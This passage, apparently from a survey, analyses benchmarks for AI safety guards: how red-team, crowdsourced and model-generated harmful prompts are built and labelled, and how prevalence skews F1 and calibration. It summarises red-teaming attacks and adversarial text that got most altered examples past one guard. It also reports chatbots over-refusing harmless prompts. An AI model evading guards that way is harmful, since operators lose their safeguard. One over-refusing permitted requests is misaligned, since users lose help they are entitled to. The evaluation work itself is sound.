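| Anthropic's red-team conversations (2022) | Crowdworkers, paid to provoke a chatbot | Anthropic's early models | Workers' ratings of their own success; no definition of harm | Original source |
| BeaverTails (2023) | First questions from those conversations, plus a second source | Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers; 14 categories, question and answer judged together | Selection, responses, labellers and policy |
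| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | Mostly language models | Three Alpaca models | People and AI together; 19 categories and three severity levels | Most of the prompts as well; the method is similar to BeaverTails |
| Aegis 1.0 (2024) | HH-RLHF preference data | Mistral | 12 annotators; 13 main categories, one label per conversation | Responses, labellers and policy |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | HH-RLHF and three other sources | Mistral, with refusals by Gemma 2 | People for conversations, language models for many responses; 12 core and 9 finer categories | More prompt sources, added refusals and separate response labels |

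Relabeling existing prompts doesn't add examples of topics they rarely cover. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that BeaverTails has too few examples of child abuse and animal abuse, two topics that were also uncommon among Anthropic's tags. In Aegis 1.0, 2,979 labels concern criminal planning, 190 concern suicide and self-harm, and 66 concern sexual content about minors. Self-harm makes up about 0.7% of the labels, far more than the 0.04% that Markov and colleagues found in real user prompts. But a test set of 1,199 examples with the same mix as Aegis 1.0 would contain only about nine self-harm cases, too few to measure recall.

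Researchers also reuse definitions of harm from earlier projects. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 23 gave none. The most reused set of prompts was AdvBench, a 2023 list of 520 harmful requests.

Descriptions of a dataset can become less accurate when later papers reuse it. The Aegis 2.0 paper says that its potentially harmful prompts come from "real-world interactions". That fits the online jailbreaks, but the HH-RLHF prompts came from people whom Anthropic paid to try to elicit harmful responses. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) describes its training data from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix as "real conversations". In BeaverTails, however, a crowdworker wrote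 the question to one chatbot and a different model answered it later, so the conversation never took place. Anyone who treats these datasets as samples of real use will overestimate how often users make harmful requests.

### Small sets written by researchers

Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2023 to find chatbots that refuse too much. It is a contrast set, a collection of harmless and harmful texts that share words or a topic but differ in meaning. Its 250 safe prompts look dangerous at first glance, like the question about killing a Python process, and its 200 unsafe prompts use similar language for harmful ends. Evaluators now also use the prompts to test guards.

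The Mandarin benchmark in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* has 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones on similar topics. In one pair, the harmful prompt spreads a rumour that eating shrimp with lemon juice produces arsenic, and the harmless one debunks it. A guard that relies on keywords will flag both or pass both, so it will get one of them wrong.

A contrast set can therefore show whether a guard responds to meaning or to surface wording. Evaluators need to look at results on both the safe and the unsafe prompts, because F1 alone can make a useless guard look better than it is. A guard that flags all 450 XSTest prompts has perfect recall and a precision of 200/450, which gives an F1 of 0.62.

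XSTest can't show how often a guard makes such mistakes in use, because its creators chose the mix of prompts. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 50 of the 250 safe prompts, or 20%. If one in 1,000 harmless messages to a chatbot resembles these prompts, the guard will wrongly flag about 200 per million harmless messages. If one in 50 does, it will flag about 4,000. Only logs can show how common such messages are. The guard's error rate on them may also differ from 20%, since real users' awkward questions may be easier or harder to classify than the researchers' examples.

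SimpleSafetyTests has no harmless prompts at all. It consists of 100 hand-written requests in five areas of serious harm, including self-harm, child abuse and scams. A guard can't make a false positive on it, so precision is always 1 and F1 depends only on recall (R):

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

A guard that catches 72 of the 100 prompts gets an F1 of 0.84, and one that flags everything gets a perfect score. Recall is a less misleading figure to report here.

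Ghosh and colleagues' results for Aegis 1.0 show how a benchmark with only harmful prompts can favor a stricter guardrail. They trained two versions of Llama Guard, one that treats the "needs caution" label as unsafe and one that treats it as safe. The stricter version caught all 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, and the more permissive one caught 98. But the permissive version had the higher F1 on two benchmarks that also include harmless texts, ToxicChat (0.68 against 0.64) and OpenAI Moderation (0.77 against 0.68).

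The difference between 98 and 100 is also too small to mean much. A guard that misses about 3% of similar requests could still get a perfect score on 100 prompts. SimpleSafetyTests works better as a minimum standard. A guard that misses many of these plain requests has a serious problem, but passing doesn't show that it can handle disguised ones. Perspective API caught 72% of the SimpleSafetyTests prompts but only 11% of the harmful question-answer pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. The formats differ and the thresholds may too, but a gap this large is a good reason to distrust a high score on an easy set.

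### When purpose-written prompts are worth using

The best argument for these sets is that they make rare harms testable. Someone who knows the subject could write 20 prompts about self-harm in an afternoon, far faster than finding them in random logs, and without exposing users' private messages. Crowdsourcing is also fairly cheap. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that their crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, although engineering and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold.

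Writers with local or specialist knowledge can also include harms that a general crowd would miss. The Taiwanese benchmark covers scams that imitate local shopping sites and insults that foreigners wouldn't recognise. Breeze Guard, built by the benchmark's creators, beat Granite Guardian 3.3 by 0.17 in overall F1 and by 0.66 on scams. They had trained it on the same six categories of harm, so its lead is probably inflated. Still, the benchmark showed that Granite Guardian is weak on local scams, which an English benchmark would not have revealed.

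Some labels remain uncertain even when the writer's intent is known. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine were accurate enough to be dangerous. Wan and colleagues found the same difficulty with computer code and with claims about unfamiliar countries. This is mainly a problem for benchmarks that test responses, because a request for a working bomb is harmful whether or not the answer is accurate.

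For prompts, the more serious weakness is that people writing deliberately harmful test messages may not sound like users who mean what they say. A person in crisis may mention self-harm indirectly or halfway through a long message about something else, while a test writer tends to put it in one clear sentence. High recall on such sentences may not carry over to real messages, so the guard still needs further testing, preferably on carefully anonymised messages from the service where it will run.

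Developers should be careful about counting results on related datasets as separate evidence. BeaverTails and both versions of Aegis draw on HH-RLHF, so they share many of the same gaps, and training a guard on one of them may expose it to prompts that appear in another.

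## Benchmarks generated by language models

Language models can write test prompts much faster than people, on any topic a developer lists, and no worker has to imagine disturbing material. However, the prompts depend heavily on the developer's instructions and the model used.

### The usual pipeline

Most developers start by drawing up a taxonomy, a structured list of harms, and collecting or generating a few seed prompts for each entry. A model then writes new prompts from the seeds, and in many projects it also disguises some of them, for example as fiction or role-play. The developers remove duplicates and failed attempts, and people or models label the rest.

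*SafetyFlow* (2025) describes a fully automated system that produced 23,446 prompts and sorted them into 7 broad areas, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. Some categories overlap. For example, "Defamation" appears under human rights, where it concerns individuals, and again under malicious use, where it typically concerns companies. *SSP-Bench* (2026) starts from red-teaming collections and reports of real AI incidents. A language model is instructed to study this material and write new prompts about the same or related harms, without role-play or hypothetical framing.

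The generator must be a model that will write harmful text. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) chose Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, because models such as GPT-4 avoid producing such content. They asked for 20 prompts at a time because smaller batches repeated one another and batches of 50 became repetitive.

Many developers now generate harmful and harmless texts in pairs. For the training data in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), 74 open models each wrote risky examples and harmless counterparts from the definition of a risk. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) shows why pairs are useful. The developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding matching unsafe ones, and trained a guard on the result. Its false-positive rate halved, but its recall fell by 17 points, apparently because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. Benchmarks also need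 pairs, because without them a guard can score well just by recognising topics.

### WildGuardMix and WildGuardTest

Rao and colleagues used nearly all of these steps to build WildGuardMix. They listed specific topics by hand, such as body shaming, under 13 kinds of harm. They then gave GPT-4 a topic and a description of the harm, and it wrote three requests at a time that a chatbot should refuse. GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts, some that only sound dangerous and others that discuss sensitive subjects safely. Together, the harmful and harmless prompts make up the plain prompts.

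To create the adversarial prompts, Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to find potentially harmful messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real conversations. GPT-4 separated what each user wanted from the tactics used to get it. A model then rewrote each plain prompt in disguised form, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Rao and colleagues disguised harmless prompts too, so a guard can't score well by flagging every elaborate prompt.

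The tactics are real but the combinations are artificial, and few users would combine seven at once. The search may also have missed the subtlest tactics, because an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation service failed to detect most of the toxic messages in ToxicChat.

Several models then answered the prompts, once with an added instruction to comply and once with one to refuse. This produced enough examples of both to test whether a guard can recognise a refusal. An early classifier had performed poorly on helpful answers that contained warnings or caveats, so Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write more of these for the training data.

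Three annotators labeled the test set, WildGuardTest. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.72 on refusals, 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful responses. The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the same items and inspected every case where it disagreed with the annotators' majority label.

The paper gives the size of the test set as 5,299 items, but that figure counts labels, with roughly 1,750 for each of the three judgments. One of its tables lists 810 harmful test prompts, while the categories in another add up to 754. *CourtGuard* also points out that merging the three labels into one, to test a guard that returns a single verdict, loses information.

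Language models wrote about 87% of the training set of WildGuardMix. Human annotators wrote 11%, and 2% came from real chat logs. GPT-4 supplied many of the labels, and OpenAI's moderation service labelled the real logs. When people checked 500 items, they agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. *GLiGuard* (2026), which trains a guard on this data, nevertheless describes the labels as human-annotated.

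Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts in WildGuardTest may not closely resemble what users write. The word "synthetic" captures this weakness, though it is too coarse a description of a benchmark with real tactics and human labels. When Rao and colleagues removed the real chat logs from WildGuard's training data, the model's F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat but by only 0.2 points on the prompts in WildGuardTest, so a developer who tested only on WildGuardTest would have concluded that the logs hardly mattered.

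### GuardSet-X

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing policies instead of its own list of harms. These policies include platform rules, company codes of conduct and government regulations. An automated agent collected them from domains such as finance, law and social media, and GPT-4o helped break them down into more than 1,000 specific rules. For each rule, models with weak safety training wrote examples that broke it, some blatantly and some subtly.

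Many of the harmless examples are "hard safe" items. A model makes each one by changing a harmful example just enough to give it a safe purpose, such as education or satire. The alarming words remain, as in XSTest's safe prompts.

The labels on these items can also be debatable. GuardSet-X labels an item safe if it has an educational purpose, but people who want harmful information often claim to have one. A guard that distrusts such claims will produce more false positives on GuardSet-X, even though the same caution might help it catch disguised requests elsewhere.

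Some domains use minimal rewrites, but for finance, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote five harmful and five harmless requests for each rule, with separate instructions for each group, so the two groups may be easier to tell apart. The best F1 score in finance was 90.4, compared with 64.0 for computer code and 67.9 for the EU AI Act. The method may explain some of this gap, although the subjects also differ.

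None of the 19 guards that Kang and colleagues tested led in every domain. Llama Guard 4 scored 62.1 on messaging platforms but only 5.3 on the EU AI Act. On social media, the guards' average precision was 0.70 and their average recall 0.48, which the researchers interpret as a preference for missing harm over raising false alarms. That may be true, but many of these guards were trained on general categories of harm, which would have given them little basis for flagging a breach of, say, a platform's rule against misrepresenting one's identity.

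The researchers also added adversarial text to harmful examples that the five strongest guards had all caught. Of the altered examples, 92.8% got past the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, but only 19.8% got past WildGuard. Granite Guardian had a slightly higher average F1 before the attacks, so a benchmark without such attacks would have ranked it above WildGuard despite this weakness.

### OR-Bench and HarmBench

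OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Cui and colleagues designed it to find chatbots that refuse too much, but the same prompts can test a guard. Mixtral wrote 2,000 harmful seed prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five harmless prompts. At first it tended to set the crime in a film or add a word such as "legal", so the researchers told it to do neither.

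Some rewritten prompts were still harmful. Three other models therefore voted on each one, and the researchers kept those that a majority considered safe. Measured against expert labels, the vote kept 96% of the safe prompts but also let through 16% of the harmful ones. If 100 out of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were harmful, the share of harmful prompts in the final set would be:

(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 16/880 = 1.8%

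Cui and colleagues report that the true starting share was below 10%, so 1.8% is a cautious estimate. Even at that rate, about 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts would be harmful.

Labelling errors matter little for the full OR-Bench set but could matter more for its "hard" subset of about 1,000 prompts. The researchers selected prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused. Models are more likely to refuse prompts that really are harmful, so the subset may contain a larger share of mislabelled prompts. The selection also raises refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. A guard's false-positive rate will probably be far higher on the hard subset than on ordinary messages, or even on the rest of OR-Bench.

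*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) differs in that people wrote its basic requests. The team used GPT-4 only to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies. Guided by that summary, several of the researchers wrote 510 harmful tasks, 110 of which include an image. The team then ran 18 red-teaming methods, most of them automated, against 33 models and defences to see which attacks could make a chatbot carry out the tasks.

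HarmBench was built to compare attacks and chatbots' resistance to them, and it contains no harmless requests. Evaluators have since adapted it to test guardrails. Rao and colleagues used 239 plain prompts in one test and 602 prompt-response pairs, nearly all with adversarial prompts, in another. They left out the tasks that come with background text, which Mazeika and colleagues had added to make the benchmark more realistic. A "HarmBench score" can therefore measure how a guardrail performs on short requests written by researchers or on responses to machine-made attacks.

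| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Disguises | Harmless items | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | GPT-4 | A model, using real users' tactics | GPT-4; some also disguised | Three people per pair |
| GuardSet-X | Models, from written rules | A few attack strategies, refined automatically | Minimal rewrites in some domains, separate prompts in finance | The generating instruction |
| OR-Bench | Mixtral | None | Mixtral's rewrites of harmful seeds | Vote by three models |
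| HarmBench (plain prompts) | Researchers | None; attacks added separately | None | The researchers, by design |

### Traces of the generator

Generated prompts often look different from real ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes them as too clean, too uniform in grammar and too explicit, and warns that a classifier may learn these features instead of the safety policy. Its developers based each generated prompt on the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing one. They also had to correct for length, because models tended to write more than requested.

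*Fence* (2026) includes instructions for a model that must tell real texts from synthetic ones. The instructions list signs of synthetic text, including generic wording, missing technical detail and unnatural coherence. In each pair of texts, the real one is safe and the synthetic one is harmful. If a guard benchmark were arranged the same way, a guard could get a perfect score by detecting synthetic text.

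#### Length and repeated phrasing

An instruction to the generator often determines how long the prompts are. Kang and colleagues told their generator to make finance requests as long as possible. *SSP-Bench* limits prompts to three sentences and 500 characters, on the grounds that real users write concisely. *SafetyFlow* reports an average prompt length of about 20 characters, roughly the length of "how to pick a lock". Real messages vary widely in length, and those in OpenAI's production traffic tended to be long, so a benchmark with a narrow range of lengths covers only some of them.

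Generated prompts can also be repetitive, like the templated attacks in Anthropic's collection. Cui and colleagues measured the similarity of their prompts on a scale where unrelated questions score about 0. A question about killing mosquitoes scores 0.77 against the same question about bedbugs, and prompts within an OR-Bench category are fairly alike, averaging about 0.55. Some prompts also contain reassuring words that the researchers had tried to ban. One published example asks for help accessing restricted data "in a legal and authorized manner". If such phrases appear mainly in harmless prompts, a guardrail could use them to identify those prompts without assessing the request itself.

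Benchmark requests written by people can also be repetitive. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found a close match elsewhere in the dataset for 16% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 3.5% of a same-sized sample of school maths problems. In AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, the figure was about 89%. Stock phrases such as "without getting caught" recur. If a guard has learned to flag such a phrase, the near-copies inflate its recall.

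#### Refusals by the generator

A language model with strong safety training may refuse to write the worst content or tone it down, which would leave a benchmark with the fewest examples of the most serious harms. Using a less restricted model reduces the problem, but not every project uses one. GPT-4 wrote the harmful requests for WildGuardTest, and o4-mini wrote those for the finance part of GuardSet-X.

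Rao and colleagues used other models to generate compliant answers to certain harmful requests because GPT-4 was too likely to refuse. Developers could reveal the gaps that such refusals leave by reporting how often the generator refused in each category of harm.

#### Labels inherited from instructions

GuardSet-X labels each item according to the instruction given to the model that wrote it, so an item is labeled unsafe if the model was told to break a rule. Models don't always succeed, so these labels can be wrong. Text meant to be a "subtle" violation can break no rule, and a rewrite meant to be safe can still be harmful.

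Even a modest rate of labelling errors limits the score an accurate guard can achieve. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled safe, but 100 of the "harmful" items are actually harmless and 50 of the "safe" items are actually harmful. A perfect guard would appear to have 100 false negatives and 50 false positives, giving it an F1 of 0.92. A guard could score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

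Labels can also pass from one dataset to another. *PolyGuard* (2025) translates WildGuardMix into other languages and keeps its safety labels. This is usually reasonable, but it repeats any labeling error in every language, and a mistranslation can make a correct label wrong.

*HaloGuard 2.0* examines 3,107 apparent errors that an intermediate version of the guard made on six benchmarks and an internal test set. It attributes 19.4% of them at least partly to wrong benchmark labels, and 18.1% to differences in policy. These figures cover only items where the guard and the label disagreed, and the guard's developers have an interest in blaming the benchmark. But even if the true share of wrong labels were half as large, it could reverse a small difference between two guards.

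### A direct comparison of human and synthetic prompts

Few studies have tested the same guards on human-written and synthetic prompts about the same harm. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did so for self-harm, using three sets of queries. The human-written set came from earlier research on detecting suicidal thoughts in social-media forums. For the "generic synthetic" set, a model received a definition of self-harm and wrote queries to test a safety filter.

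The third set came from NodeSyn, a more structured method that the researchers developed themselves. A specially trained model broke self-harm down into three levels of increasingly specific topics. Another model searched for relevant sources and user groups, and a generator then wrote queries for particular topics, groups and countries.

The researchers didn't name the three guards. They reported how many queries each guard passed as safe, which gives the following flag rates:

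| Guard | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.4% | 64.4% | 27.1% |
| B | 86.3% | 88.8% | 43.7% |
| C | 59.7% | 98.0% | 52.9% |

All three guards flagged NodeSyn's queries least often. Rashid and colleagues conclude that guards detect explicit content but miss more subtle queries. This is plausible, but the flag rates alone can't show it, because reviewers checked whether the queries were about self-harm, not whether a guard should flag them. Many of NodeSyn's queries also reflect the concerns of researchers or healthcare professionals. If a nurse asks how to assess an old injury, the question is about self-harm but a guard should let it through. If only half of NodeSyn's queries were harmful, a perfect guard would flag 50%, close to Guard C's result.

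A high flag rate doesn't make a set a better test. Guard C flagged 98% of the generic synthetic queries, perhaps because they were blunt and easy to recognise, but a guard that flagged everything would have reached 100%. In the human-written set, the correct verdict on posts from people in distress depends on the policy, because these posts may call for support rather than blocking.

The choice of set also changes which guard looks strictest. Guard C flagged the smallest share of the human-written queries but the largest share of both synthetic sets. It was the only guard given a written policy for the test. That policy mentions suicide instructions, which may have helped it flag explicit requests. Three guards are too few to establish a general pattern, but developers can't assume that synthetic and human-written sets will produce the same results.

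Rashid and colleagues also collected four chatbots' responses to the queries. For NodeSyn's queries, an automated rater rated between 10% and 25% of each chatbot's responses unsafe or risky, while the guards flagged between 0.6% and 4.2% of the exchanges. The researchers consider this gap a serious weakness in the guards. However, the rater could mark a response as risky for failing to offer sources of help, and a guard designed to detect harmful content would not be expected to flag that omission.

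A fairer comparison would have people label every query under one policy and include harmless queries in each set. Researchers could then compare recall and false-positive rates separately and see whether synthetic prompts are harder for guards or just more often harmless.

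## How the share of harmful examples changes the score

About 7% of the messages in ToxicChat are harmful, compared with 44% of the prompts in XSTest and all of those in SimpleSafetyTests. These shares result from how each benchmark was built, and they change a guard's F1 even if the guard makes mistakes at the same rate on all three.

### F1 as a function of prevalence

Let R be a guard's recall, f its false-positive rate and p the prevalence. A benchmark of N texts then has pN harmful texts and (1 − p)N harmless ones, so the expected counts are:

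- true positives: pRN
- false negatives: p(1 − R)N
- false positives: (1 − p)fN

Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and dividing the top and bottom by pN gives:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f × (1 − p)/p)

The term (1 − p)/p is the number of harmless texts for each harmful one. It is 1 at 50% prevalence, about 13 at 7% and 99 at 1%. This ratio multiplies the false-positive rate, so a false-positive rate that hardly affects the score on a balanced benchmark can greatly lower it when harmful texts are rare.

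The table applies the formula to three invented guards and to a filter that flags everything.

| Prevalence | R = 0.90, f = 0.05 | Guard A: R = 0.95, f = 0.15 | Guard B: R = 0.75, f = 0.02 | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 7% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The score in the first column drops from 0.95 to 0.26 even though the guard is the same. About 95% of its flags are correct when 50% of examples are harmful, but only 15% are correct when 1% are harmful. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that so many false alarms can lead people to ignore the real ones.

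Guard A has a higher F1 score than Guard B on the balanced benchmark, but a much lower one when 7% of messages are harmful. Their scores are equal at a prevalence of about 32%. In 10,000 messages with 7% prevalence, A would catch 665 of the 700 harmful ones and wrongly flag 1,395 harmless ones, while B would catch 525 and wrongly flag 186. Choosing A therefore means eight to nine extra false alarms for each extra harmful message caught. That could be a good trade for a service used by children and a terrible one for a writing assistant, but F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is.

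When every text is harmful, the last term in the formula disappears, leaving 2R / (1 + R), which applies to SimpleSafetyTests. At other prevalences, a guardrail that flags everything scores 2p / (1 + p), a useful baseline for judging published results.

### Opposite errors on balanced data

A balanced benchmark penalises a guard that flags everything, but a single overall score can still hide which errors the guard makes. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu took about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and tested general-purpose language models as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

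Llama's accuracy was 54% and OLMo's was 68%, but the usual F1 ranks Llama higher. Hu's error rates imply an F1 of about 0.67 for Llama, the same score as flagging everything would get, and 0.59 for OLMo. If 7% of the examples were harmful, the same error rates would give Llama 0.14 and OLMo 0.33. Hu avoids this reversal by reporting macro-F1, which averages the F1 for harmful examples with the F1 for harmless ones. OLMo's macro-F1 is 0.64 and Llama's is 0.44.

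These error patterns held when Hu repeated the runs or left out any one benchmark. But when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed in four of 12 tests, all with OLMo or another model, Gemma-2-9B. Some of OLMo's misses may therefore come from a bias towards one answer letter.

Hu also tested four dedicated guards on the same items, leaving out a benchmark of moral judgments that didn't fit the guards' purpose. All four had lower average false-positive rates than the general-purpose models' mean of 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed about 35% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

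To show how prevalence affects the choice of model, Hu calculates a cost:

cost = (1 − p) × f + p × λ × (1 − R)

The weighted error counts each miss as λ false alarms. When λ is 1, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the six general-purpose models, whether 1%, 5% or 10% of examples are harmful. When λ is 5 or 10, OLMo has the lowest weighted error only if 1% are harmful.

At 1% prevalence with λ = 10, a filter that never flags anything would have a weighted error of 0.10, compared with about 0.15 for OLMo. On these assumptions, none of the six models would be worth running. However, the false-positive rates come from benchmarks with many provocative but harmless items, and would probably be lower on ordinary messages.

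### A comparison that ranks guards by recall

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 texts and ranked them by recall, on the grounds that missed harm is worse than a false alarm. Of these texts, 54.7% are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 guards. It would also rank first, with a recall of 100%.

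The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked first, with a recall of 84%. According to the published confusion matrix, it also flagged about 46% of the harmless texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75% of the harmful texts and flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. Harsh and colleagues call guards like this "dangerously conservative", but a developer can't tell from recall alone whether a guard fits that description.

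These false-positive rates are probably much higher than the guards would have in ordinary use. All the harmless texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with toxicity scores from Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text harmful if any of seven scores exceeded 0.5. If they had used 0.3 instead, they would have labelled 90.6% of the benchmark harmful. About four-fifths of the "harmless" texts must therefore have a highest score between 0.3 and 0.5, so most are borderline cases. The three other sources supplied only harmful texts, although one of them, BeaverTails, has plenty of safe examples that the researchers could have kept.

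Their test of different cut-offs shows how much the labels matter. The guards' verdicts stayed the same throughout, but their F1 scores changed:

| Guard | Cut-off 0.3 (90.6% harmful) | Cut-off 0.5 (54.7% harmful) | Cut-off 0.7 (24.5% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
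| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |
| Flags everything (calculated) | 0.951 | 0.707 | 0.394 |

Ranking the five guards by F1 gives exactly opposite orders at cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, which is true for recall but not for F1. They also defend the 0.5 cut-off by saying that F1 peaks there, although all five guards score higher at 0.4. Moving the cut-off changes which texts count as harmful as well as how many, so this isn't a pure test of prevalence. But a benchmark's makers have to choose a cut-off, and here the guard with the best F1 depends on that choice.

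Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict is a cleaner example because the labels stay fixed. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, which puts Qwen3Guard first on this benchmark. Counting it as safe lowers recall from 84% to 47% and F1 from 0.76 to 0.61, but it also cuts the false-positive rate from 46% to about 7%. If 7% of examples were harmful and both pairs of rates held, counting it as safe would instead give the higher F1, 0.39 compared with 0.21.

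### Two prevalences for one benchmark

Harmful examples make up about 7% of ToxicChat's full test half, which Artificial Analysis uses, but 12.7% of the human-annotated part, which *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* uses. A guard with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would have an F1 of 0.80 on the human-annotated part. If both rates stayed the same, its F1 on the full test half would be about 0.70.

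The real gap is probably smaller. An automatic filter had already classified the extra messages as harmless, so most guards should rarely flag them. If a guard flagged none of them, its F1 would stay at 0.80, because F1 doesn't count true negatives. A reader who doesn't know which part an evaluator used should still be wary of differences of up to ten points between papers.

Prevalence could also explain a puzzling result in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*. Granite Guardian 3.3 had a lower F1 on ToxicChat (0.65) than on the Aegis test set (0.87), where 65% of the prompts are harmful, but its AUC was slightly higher on ToxicChat (0.94 against 0.92). AUC is the probability that a guard scores a randomly chosen harmful text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on prevalence. A guard with a recall of 0.81 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 on both sets would get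 exactly these two F1 scores. Granite Guardian's real rates may differ between the sets, but the F1 gap alone is not evidence that ToxicChat is harder for it.

Breeze Guard's results are more extreme. In reasoning mode, its AUC falls from 0.84 on ToxicChat to 0.70 on Aegis, while its F1 rises from 0.49 to 0.83. Labeling every Aegis example harmful would give an F1 of 0.79, only 0.04 lower than Breeze Guard's.

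Averaging F1 over several benchmarks doesn't remove the effect. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuardTest, and nearly half the prompts in the last two are harmful. Guard A would beat guard B by about four points on each of those two but lose by 26 on ToxicChat, which would put B ahead overall. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity separately, which are more useful to a developer than the average.

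### Thresholds and calibration

A guard's probability score can also become misleading when prevalence changes. A guard is calibrated if its scores match how often texts are harmful, so that 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a balanced benchmark, where there are nine harmful texts for every harmless one among those scored at 0.9. At 7% prevalence, there are about 13 harmless texts for each harmful one overall. The ratio of harmful to harmless texts scored at 0.9 therefore falls from 9 to about 0.68, so only 40% of them would be harmful. At 1% prevalence, 8% would be harmful. These figures assume that the harmful and harmless texts are each otherwise similar to those in the benchmark, which is rarely quite true.

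Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks. They grouped each guard's verdicts by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The weighted average of these gaps, the calibration error, was 5.0% for WildGuard on XSTest, 19.8% on ToxicChat and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. Differences in wording and policy, as well as in the share of harmful examples, may contribute to this variation.

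One common fix is temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a model's scores more or less extreme. Liu and colleagues chose that number using XSTest and applied it everywhere. This reduced the original Llama Guard's error on XSTest from 20.5% to 9.4% but raised its error on ToxicChat from 11.0% to 11.3%. Hu had far better results with general-purpose models, reducing their errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. However, Hu fitted the number on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of sources and the same share of harmful examples, an advantage that a developer moving from a benchmark to live traffic doesn't have.

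Temperature scaling is also the wrong correction for a change in prevalence. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, but every score should fall when harmful examples become rarer.

The best threshold also depends on the share of harmful examples. In simulated forecasts of rare events, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found that the threshold with the highest F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as prevalence fell from 1% to one in a million. Few developers deal with harm that rare, but the same logic suggests that a threshold tuned for F1 on a balanced benchmark will be too low for ordinary traffic.

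The share of harmful examples in the training data can have a similar effect. *TWGuard* (2026) trained one version of its guard on data with the natural share of harmful examples, 7.2%, and another on balanced data. The first version had higher precision, fewer false positives and a slightly better F1, but slightly lower recall.

### Recall at a matched false-positive rate

It is fairer to compare guards' recall after setting each one's threshold so that they all wrongly flag the same share of a common set of harmless texts, such as 1%. Neither recall nor this false-positive rate depends on prevalence. Guards A and B, for example, may just be using different thresholds. If A's recall were 0.80 at a false-positive rate of 2%, A would be the better guard at that setting, despite its poor F1 at 7% prevalence.

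Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, also doesn't depend on prevalence, but it gives both the same weight. On this measure, A would score higher, 0.90 to 0.865, even for a service where only one message in 1,000 was harmful. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes the same objection in medical imaging, where a scan-reading system with good balanced accuracy can still raise too many false alarms to manage.

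Matching false-positive rates requires a numerical score, which several commercial guards don't provide. For those, evaluators can report both recall and the false-positive rate, and developers can calculate F1 from them using their own prevalence of harmful texts. Matching also requires many harmless texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 250 safe prompts in XSTest would most likely produce no false alarms, and the 2,491 in the human-annotated part of ToxicChat would produce two or three.

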